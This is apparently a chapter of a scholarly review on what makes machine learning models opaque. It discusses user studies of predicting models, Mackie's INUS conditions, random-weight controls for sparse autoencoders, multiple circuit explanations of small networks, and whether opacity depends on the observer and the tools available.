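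The eight-input model was harder to predict than it needed to be. Bathrooms and square feet had the same weights in both models and the rounded predictions matched, so a reader of the longer formula could have ignored the other six inputs and still predicted the model's output correctly for every ordinary apartment, but nothing on the screen showed this. The model's size did make it harder to predict, but the added difficulty came from terms that a good summary would have left out.

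### Following advice and catching mistakes

Being able to predict a model didn't make people more willing to follow it. On ordinary apartments, participants who saw the two-input model's arithmetic gave estimates that differed from the model's predictions about as much as those of participants who had the eight-input model with its arithmetic hidden. The first group did report slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On average, participants in every group would have made better estimates by copying the model.

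That comparison changes two properties at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. In the full analysis of the first experiment, visible arithmetic made people deviate slightly more from the model's advice. In a third experiment, with 1,000 people, the effect seems to have been the opposite. The safest reading is that visibility has no large or stable effect on whether people take good advice.

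To test whether people could catch the model's mistakes, the researchers used apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even if only one person is likely to live there. It priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at about $1.5 million, which was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's arithmetic gave estimates closer to this price than people who couldn't.

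Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. One was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. Participants had just written down a guess at the model's prediction. Those who saw the model's arithmetic guessed accurately, so they started from a high number. Those who didn't see it wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the apartment's odd layout, so they started from a lower number, which helped them. The other explanation was that a screen full of numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

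In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they knew there was a model, and seeing the model's arithmetic no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. A fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the step of guessing the model's prediction, to remove that source of anchoring. Half the participants also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the arithmetic again did worse without the warning, but there was no significant difference when the warning was shown.

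This supports the distraction explanation, since the harm appeared without the earlier guess and the warning to look at the apartment largely removed it. But the warning also included an instruction to account for the odd layout when estimating the price. Some people may have noticed the extra bathrooms without the warning but deferred to a formula that looked reasonable, and felt free to disagree with it only after they read the warning.

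Visible internals can still help people find mistakes. The researchers knew which apartments the model would misprice because they had seen from its weights how much it added to the price for a bathroom. Auditing the formula is a different task from pricing one apartment after another, and the experiments tested only pricing.

### Length, new concepts and repetition

"Size" can mean the number of rules, the length of each rule or the number of ideas a reader has to learn. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied these separately in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. Participants read rules that supposedly came from a machine learning system, but the researchers had written them by hand to control their structure. The rules described what food or medicine suited an alien. For example, a rule might recommend dairy or vegetables if the weather was rainy and the alien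 was grumpy. The fictional setting prevented participants from relying on what they already knew.

Participants had to work out a recommendation, check one, or decide whether it would still suit the alien after one fact changed. The table shows roughly how much longer participants took to answer correctly for each addition.

| Addition to the explanation | Extra time |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1 second |
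| One more term in each recommendation | 2 seconds |
| One more new concept | 6 seconds |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 1–2 seconds (not significant) |

A new concept here is a combination of conditions that the rules use more than once, such as "rainy and grumpy, or hungry". Some explanations named the combination and defined it on a separate line, while others spelled it out each time. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the concepts had names. Lage and colleagues suggest that the extra lines may have made the explanation harder to scan.

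Participants could skip a line that didn't apply to their alien, but the researchers made sure that every new concept was needed for the answer. An extra concept therefore added a step of reasoning as well as an unfamiliar idea, so the experiment doesn't quite show that novelty is worse than length. A fairer comparison would add the same number of necessary steps with familiar concepts.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so they probably dealt with harder explanations by slowing down. The analysis also left out anyone who failed the practice questions, which reduced 900 participants to 367 and removed most of the people who found even the simplest rules confusing. Participants were, however, less accurate at judging the effect of a changed fact than at working out a recommendation.

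They also rated longer explanations and those with more new concepts as harder to use, which matched their response times. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), however, found that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them. It tested five ways of explaining models of text and tables, and only two clearly helped people predict a model's output.

### Trees, linear models and small networks

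Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, compared types of model directly. Each participant worked out the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression model and a small neural network, then said what each would output if one input changed slightly. The data was artificial and simple enough for all three types to classify perfectly, so differences in accuracy or in the difficulty of the task can't explain the results. These are the percentages of correct answers from the 930 participants in the analysis:

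| | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would be right half the time on either question alone. People calculated a network's output somewhat better than chance, but they did no better than chance on a changed input, even with their earlier calculations in front of them. A person can apparently work through a network line by line and learn almost nothing about how it will respond to a different input. This is good evidence that understanding involves more than simulatability.

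Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to produce each output. In one of their trees, a path with 5 branch points took 17 operations and a path with 10 took 32. Accuracy clearly fell as the count rose for decision trees, but not for the other two types. Every network needed more operations than every logistic regression model, so the networks' lower scores could be due to the extra arithmetic, the hidden layer or both. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these. Testing a logistic regression model with as many operations as a network would have helped, although that model would also have needed more inputs.

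The presentation differed too. Participants saw the tree as a diagram and the other models as worksheets of multiplications, some with negative decimals. Part of the tree's advantage may therefore be that following arrows is easier than doing arithmetic.

### When interpretable models were no easier

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) got a very different result in *It's Just Not That Simple*. They ran two studies with 168 participants each. In one, people who worked in schools used models that predicted whether a student would fail, and in the other, people who worked in property used models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant used one supposedly interpretable model (a decision tree or a linear regression) and one black box (a random forest). Some saw the black box with SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a particular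 prediction.

Participants tried to predict a model's output and name its most important input. Their performance did not differ significantly between interpretable models and black boxes on either task. They also rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree named the input at the top as the most important, even though the instructions had given them the correct ranking.

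Everyone saw that ranking, including the people with a black box, so the studies compared a ranking alone with a ranking plus a tree, a formula or a SHAP chart. The additions made no consistent difference. The studies didn't show that a random forest is as easy to understand as a tree when people have only the model.

The participants also knew a lot about schools or houses. A teacher who knows nothing about the model can still guess that a student with poor grades will probably fail, and such guesses would narrow the gap between model types. Slack and colleagues ruled them out by using artificial data. Each person also predicted only one output per model, so the studies could easily have missed a moderate difference. Bell and colleagues are right that calling a model "interpretable" doesn't guarantee that people will understand it, but their evidence that the two groups of models are equal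 is fairly weak.

### Complex algorithms that people can predict

A model's size might hardly matter if people can use what they already know to predict its behavior. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested this with 25 algorithms that rank political posts on social media, assigning about 50 people to each. Participants saw posts that the algorithm had ranked high and low, but no description of how it worked. After some practice with feedback, they predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher.

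The researchers expected people to succeed only if an algorithm met three conditions. Its concept had to come readily to mind, the concept had to form a single idea, and people applying it had to reach the same answers as the algorithm. Accuracy averaged 85% for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the rest, compared with 50% for guessing. The lowest result in the first group was 80%, and the highest in the second was 62%.

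Two of the predictable algorithms used GPT-4o, a large language model, to judge how well written or how factual a post seemed. But people did little better than chance when an algorithm calculated what share of a post's punctuation was commas, a simple calculation that hardly anyone thought of. A model's output can therefore be predictable even if the model has a huge number of parameters or does a complicated calculation, and it can be hard to predict even if the calculation is simple.

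No condition had a significant effect alone, and neither did any pair. Starting from an algorithm that met none of the conditions and adding each one separately would therefore have suggested that none matters. But part of this result is true almost by definition, because people who apply the right concept and reach the same answers as the algorithm will predict it well. How often people found the concept is more informative. In the group that met all three conditions, 61% described the algorithm's rule correctly or nearly so, compared with less than 1% of the others.

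Participants could also predict accurately without knowing the real rule. About 8% scored at least 80% with a theory that matched it poorly or not at all. For example, someone who thinks an algorithm ranks posts by views will predict well if it actually ranks them by likes, because popular posts have many of both. Even someone who correctly predicts that GPT-4o will prefer the better-written post doesn't know how its weights produce that judgment. Opaque models can therefore be predictable, which matters to social media users but doesn't help an expert who wants to know why the model works.

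### Newer tests of visible logic

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) re-examined whether people follow a model more when they can see how it works. The 280 participants estimated hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time. The model added up six curves, one for each input, and about half the participants saw the curves. Some participants had to accept or reject the model's predictions as a whole, while others could adjust them.

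People who saw the curves were not significantly more likely to choose to use the model, and their errors were only slightly lower. This agrees with the apartment experiments, although the task was different and the model was not linear. Seeing the curves may still have a small benefit, since 280 people in six groups is not a large sample. Being allowed to adjust the predictions did make people more willing to use the model.

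In contrast, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) found that transparency helped in a clinical task. It compared transparent and black-box assistance for people marking arousals, which are brief awakenings during sleep. Transparent assistance improved their F1 score, which penalises both missed events and false alarms, by about 18% on average, and by about 30% when they used the system to check work they had already done. The improvement in total arousal counts was not statistically significant.

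The timing may help to reconcile this with the apartment experiments. There too, visible arithmetic did no detectable harm to people's ability to correct mistakes when they made their own estimates first. In both cases, people had looked closely at the material before the model could distract them. Nobody has tested this explanation across the two tasks, which also differ in the kind of help people got and how much they knew about the subject.

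### From a few inputs to large networks

None of these experiments used a large network whose internals people could read. Slack and colleagues found that people consistently failed with their largest networks, which needed more than about 100 operations. Kimi K3 performs billions for every word it generates, so nobody will understand it by working through its arithmetic. Any explanation has to be a summary, and it is unclear how far findings about short explanations apply to very long ones.

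At the six seconds per new concept that Lage and colleagues measured, a reader would need about 26 minutes for the 257 influential neurons that Arora and colleagues found behind one question about a state capital. The same reader would need 18 days without sleep for the more than 257,000 neurons that might have good descriptions for a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model. But nobody tested more than five concepts at once. Søgaard's argument from limited memory suggests that beyond some number, people would forget the early concepts and take longer over each one. Experts, however, might group related neurons and need far less time.

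The inputs in these experiments were also mostly familiar, such as bathrooms, so the experiments mostly tested whether people could combine familiar quantities. A neuron in a language model may have no familiar meaning, or several. The experiments hardly address this problem, except through the aliens' invented concepts and the hidden neurons in the small networks, and none of them varied whether neurons share meanings while holding size fixed. They also tested only inference opacity.

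Most participants were members of the public who spent less than half an hour on the task, whereas experts may spend a day on one circuit and can use software to test their ideas. Experts would probably cope better with eight inputs. They might also overlook fewer odd cases when a screen is full of numbers, but this is much less certain.

Larger studies are expensive, so some researchers now replace the human readers with language models, which read an explanation and predict what the explained model will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these language models can make their predictions without using the explanation. A language model that already knows the answer to a question can often guess what another model will answer, so a high score may not show whether the explanation would help a person.

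## Limits of naming one property as the cause

### More than one route to opacity

Mill warned that the same effect can have different causes on different occasions. Many things can kill a person, so we can't tell from a death alone which of them was responsible. This plurality of causes is a particular problem for his method of agreement, in which an investigator looks for the one circumstance that all cases of an effect share. Someone who has seen only large opaque models might conclude that size is the cause of opacity, when some other property could make a small model just as opaque.

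In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie used the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't sufficient for the fire, which also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a well-placed sprinkler. It wasn't necessary either, since an overturned lit oil stove could also have burned the house down. But it was an essential part of one set of conditions that together were sufficient. Mackie called this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

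Candidate causes of opacity could work in the same way. Suppose, purely for illustration, that

opaque = (large and mixed meanings) or (nonlinear and densely connected).

Each of the four properties is then an INUS condition, and none is necessary or sufficient by itself. The 432-parameter network that the Alignment Research Center could not fully explain might be opaque by the second route. A model with all four properties would stay opaque if an engineer removed any one of them, so testing each removal separately would not reveal a cause. To make the model transparent, the engineer would have to remove one property from each route at the same time, for example by giving each neuron a single meaning and cutting most of the connections. The earlier two-by-two example had only one route, so removing either property was enough.

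Several combinations of properties can each make a model opaque, even if the properties never interact. Suppose size adds 4 units of difficulty, mixed meanings 3, dense connections 3 and depth 2, and experts fail to understand any model with a total of 6 or more. Size plus any one of the other properties is then enough, and so are mixed meanings plus dense connections. There are therefore four sufficient pairs, although each property always adds the same amount.

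Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a similar pattern in the causes of language models' answers. He started from a demonstration in Cammarata's essay, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", the character it had to identify first. Yavuz used three smaller models and a set of similar two-step questions. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with their activity on the easier first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". He then repeated this for all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

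In one model, four neurons were enough to make "Simba" more likely than "Scar". Across all three models, the full group of 12 neurons reversed the model's preference in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse it. The neurons' effects roughly added up, and only about 1% of pairs clearly interacted, so the alternatives arose mainly because different combinations could add up to enough to reverse the preference. These neurons are causes of an answer rather than of opacity. Yavuz also didn't check the non-overlapping subsets by having the models write out their answers. Applying the method to properties of whole models would take far more computation, since each combination would need its own training run.

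Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by asking how opaque a model is instead of whether it is opaque. In the example with four properties, the contributions of 4, 3, 3 and 2 are a complete answer, and the rival sufficient combinations appear only because of the cut-off at 6. A graded measure doesn't help when properties really interact, because each one's contribution then depends on the others. If Søgaard's hypothesis that no small model is opaque is correct, size is part of every sufficient combination, which gives researchers another way to single out one property.

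Mackie's account also allows one property to be the cause in a particular case, provided that no other sufficient set of conditions was present. For example, when Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of AlexNet, the rotation caused the network to lose concept detectors, though other networks may be hard to read for different reasons.

### Interpretability scores for untrained networks

A well-controlled experiment can still mislead if its measure doesn't track understanding. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the standard analysis they used tested many places without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many tools for interpreting AI similarly find plausible explanations in networks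 with random weights.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested sparse autoencoders in this way. They compared trained Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with untrained versions of each. One version had the model's starting weights, and others had random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. As a control, they also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

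Researchers trained autoencoders on the activity of trained models, untrained models and a noise control, then picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature and used the description to judge whether the right words were marked in new passages. Across model sizes and layers, untrained models scored much closer to trained models than to the noise control. An untrained model has learned nothing, so a high score can't show that anyone understands what a model has learned.

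The likely explanation is that the text itself has structure, which random weights don't destroy. If a layer's input is x = Dz, where z lists the features present and D gives their directions, then multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same features in new directions. In one randomised model, one layer's autoencoder found a feature for the word "small", and another layer's found one for "tasks". Descriptions of such features can be accurate, but they describe the text rather than anything the model computes.

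Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised models when they used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. It rose from earlier to later layers in trained models, but in randomised models it was usually lower and did not rise like this. They therefore conclude that average scores miss a real difference, and do not claim that autoencoders find nothing a model has learned.

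*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a different control, which kept the language model's trained weights but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In one version, the autoencoder's directions had to stay near their random starting points. Descriptions of its features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder of the same type.

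This result counts less against autoencoders than it seems to, because a direction could turn by up to 37 degrees and still count as "near" its starting position. A direction that turns 37 degrees can reach a similarity of 0.6 (where 1 is a perfect match) with a feature that was at right angles to it, so the restricted version could still learn a lot. When the directions were fixed, one type of autoencoder captured only 58% of the variation in the model's activity, compared with 85% without restrictions.

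Their test on synthetic data is more troubling. The data had 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs captured 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

The scoring procedure adds more uncertainty. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues report in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that scores for machine-written descriptions depend heavily on how researchers produce and test the descriptions, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin examines a standard set of tests for autoencoders and advises researchers to stop using two of them.

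Untrained controls would also be useful in experiments on the causes of opacity. In the *Sparse Transformer* experiment, limiting the number of active neurons raised description scores by about 20 points. Running the same test on untrained copies would show how much of this gain comes from the limit itself and how much from what the networks learned. These controls take little compute because the copies need no training. If training had no effect on scores, a trained network would have a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5%, of outscoring all 20 random copies.

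Some evidence is less vulnerable to this objection. Gao and colleagues found a bracket-counting circuit and used it to predict a mistake that the full model then made. An untrained network can't close brackets, so no circuit in it could lead to a successful prediction of this kind.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even for a trained network, more than one explanation can pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

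The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to try every possible circuit, and 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own. They found an average of 535.8 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, or more than 45,000 in total. They also started with two algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent each step. An algorithm passed if changing one of its steps always had the same effect on the output as the corresponding change in the network. Both algorithms passed, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

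Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other logic gates and with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. The table gives the median number of explanations per network.

| | Two neurons per layer | Five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit, then interpret it | 38 | 910,000 |
| Choose an algorithm, then locate it | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The true totals are higher than the counts found, because the search in these larger experiments excluded circuits that used most of the network. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

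If the number of valid explanations measures opacity, wider networks are far more opaque. But when Gao and colleagues widened their sparse models without adding nonzero weights, the circuits became smaller, which suggests that width reduces opacity. The results don't conflict, because the two kinds of network are very different, but whether width seems to cause opacity or reduce it could depend on the measure a researcher chooses. The results for several gates are also odd, since by this count a harder task makes a network less opaque.

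Part of the multiplicity may come from the kind of explanation that Méloux and colleagues allowed. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. If each activity value must be labeled 0 or 1, the cutoff can fall between 0 and 1, which makes the neuron an OR gate, or between 1 and 2, which makes it an AND gate. Both descriptions fit, but a single explanation, that the neuron adds its inputs, covers both.

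Méloux and colleagues also consider whether it matters if a network has multiple explanations. Classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Several explanations of a network might likewise all be useful for predicting and controlling it, but that would be less satisfying to someone who wants to know which algorithm the network actually uses.

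The evidence for larger models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters also have more than one valid circuit for a task, but that these circuits do the same job and are interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured whether its own circuits were interchangeable and found that they were not. If the first result is typical, an expert who understands one circuit has learned most of what matters, but if the second is, two experts could both follow accepted methods and reach different conclusions about the same model.

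### Whether the task requires a complicated model

A network's opacity might depend less on its properties than on the task it performs. If every accurate model of a task is complicated, changing the architecture can only move that complexity to another part of the model.

Rudin's 2018 paper linked the opacity of deep models to their recursive structure. But in an interview by Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin says that simple models can be as accurate as complex ones for many decisions about loans, criminal risk and healthcare, because the outcomes are noisy. Two people with identical records may behave differently, and no model can predict that difference from their records.

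Noise can hide a complicated rule's advantage over a simpler one. Suppose chance reverses 30% of outcomes, so that even a perfect rule is right only 70% of the time. A simpler rule that disagrees with it about 5% of people is right 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 68% of the time, so noise shrinks the gap between them from five points to two. In a test on 200 people, the rules would disagree about ten of them, and the perfect rule would be right about roughly seven. Two equally good rules that disagreed about ten people would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

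Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set and expects that a large set will often include a simple model. An input that is important in one model may be unimportant in another, so explaining a single model doesn't show which inputs matter for the task. Similarly, the opacity of one accurate model isn't evidence that the task requires an opaque model.

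Rudin became interested in simple models while working on New York's power grid, where a black-box model gave senseless advice about what to repair. The simple models that replaced it became much more accurate, but only after engineers had used them to find faults in both the data and the models. A readable model can therefore help people correct the data, a benefit that a comparison on a fixed dataset would miss. But the black box might also have improved with better data, so this case doesn't show that simple models are inherently more accurate.

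The argument from noise doesn't apply to every task. People nearly always agree on whether a clear photograph shows a cat, and a computer program usually either passes its tests or fails them, yet nobody has written a short rule for recognising cats or for writing good programs.

Nobody has proved that such rules don't exist either. Most possible rules have no short description. With 30 yes-or-no inputs there are about a billion combinations, and a complete list of answers takes one bit for each. Fewer than one rule in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than its list, because there are far fewer short descriptions than rules. But useful tasks are not random choices from all possible rules, and mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the length of the shortest description. People can therefore say only that they know of no short rule for recognizing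 cats.

A short description of a network might not help people understand it. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play Go by playing against itself. Its code and random seeds are in effect a short description of the finished network, because rerunning the code with the same seeds would in principle produce the same weights. But reading the code doesn't reveal why the network rates one move above another.

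Even a complicated task can't account for all of a model's opacity. Rotating a layer of AlexNet removed most of its concept detectors without changing the task or the network's outputs. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center also built a 22-neuron network by hand that outperformed the trained network they couldn't fully explain. At least for that task, an accurate and understandable model was possible, but training produced a different one.

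### Opaque to whom

The same model may be opaque to one person and clear to another. In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine argue that opacity depends on users' purposes, background knowledge and mental abilities. They criticise what they call the received view, that opacity is an intrinsic property of a system.

In one example, scientists who study human vision consider deep networks more transparent than rule-based models, because a deep network can show how a brain-like system might process visual information. In another, a biologist who wants to know how mutations lead to a disease finds a decision tree and a deep network equally opaque, because neither reveals the biological mechanism.

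In these examples, both the observer and the question change. The biologist may be able to read the decision tree and still not understand the disease. Facchini and Termine call this link opacity, and it resembles the missing theory of particles that Boge and Grünke describe. The vision scientists value deep networks as models of the brain, even if they can't explain a particular network's outputs. Neither example shows that experts who ask the same question about the same model will disagree about how opaque it is.

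Facchini and Termine's access opacity is closer to opacity in the sense used here because it concerns how the system itself works. Apart from secrecy, they trace it to the user's knowledge and skills and to the system's size and format, so it depends on both the user and the system. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif finds the same dependence in Humphreys's definition. On Greif's reading, a process is essentially opaque to people if they have no realistic way to overcome their own limits, even if some other possible mind could understand it.

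Which of two models is more opaque can depend on who is trying to understand them and what question they are asking. In the complexity proofs, for instance, decision trees were easier than linear classifiers for one question and harder for another. A defender of the received view could compare opacity to weight. Whether a suitcase is too heavy to lift depends on who is lifting it, but one suitcase still weighs more than another. Likewise, if experts had to understand two models with the same tools and in the same amount of time, any difference in their success would be due to the models. This comparison works only if the order of the models stays the same across people and questions.

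Mackie's account of causal claims is a compromise. People who blame a fire on a short circuit take the oxygen in the air for granted, and Mackie called such background conditions the claim's causal field. Someone who says that size causes opacity likewise takes for granted the limits of human memory and of experts' tools. The full claim would be that size makes models opaque to human experts using the tools of 2026. Experiments can test that claim, although it may stop being true as the tools change.

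### Whether better tools remove opacity

If opacity depends on the available tools, a better tool can remove it, and a network that experts couldn't understand in 2023 was opaque then even if they understand it now. If opacity is intrinsic, the network was always less opaque than it seemed, and the better tool made this visible, as Cammarata says of neurons that looked confused under weaker tools. This is partly a disagreement about words, because the network's weights don't change.

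The tools do matter when researchers compare models. Suppose an old tool explains 30% of the neurons in one design and 60% in another, while a new tool explains 85% in both. The difference found with the old tool came from the combination of design and tool, not from the design alone. Similarly, when Colin and colleagues corrected the two-choice task for guessing by elimination, the order of two image networks reversed. In contrast, when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used a different language model to write rules about weights, the scores changed a great deal but the order of the four models stayed the same, which makes their ranking more credible.
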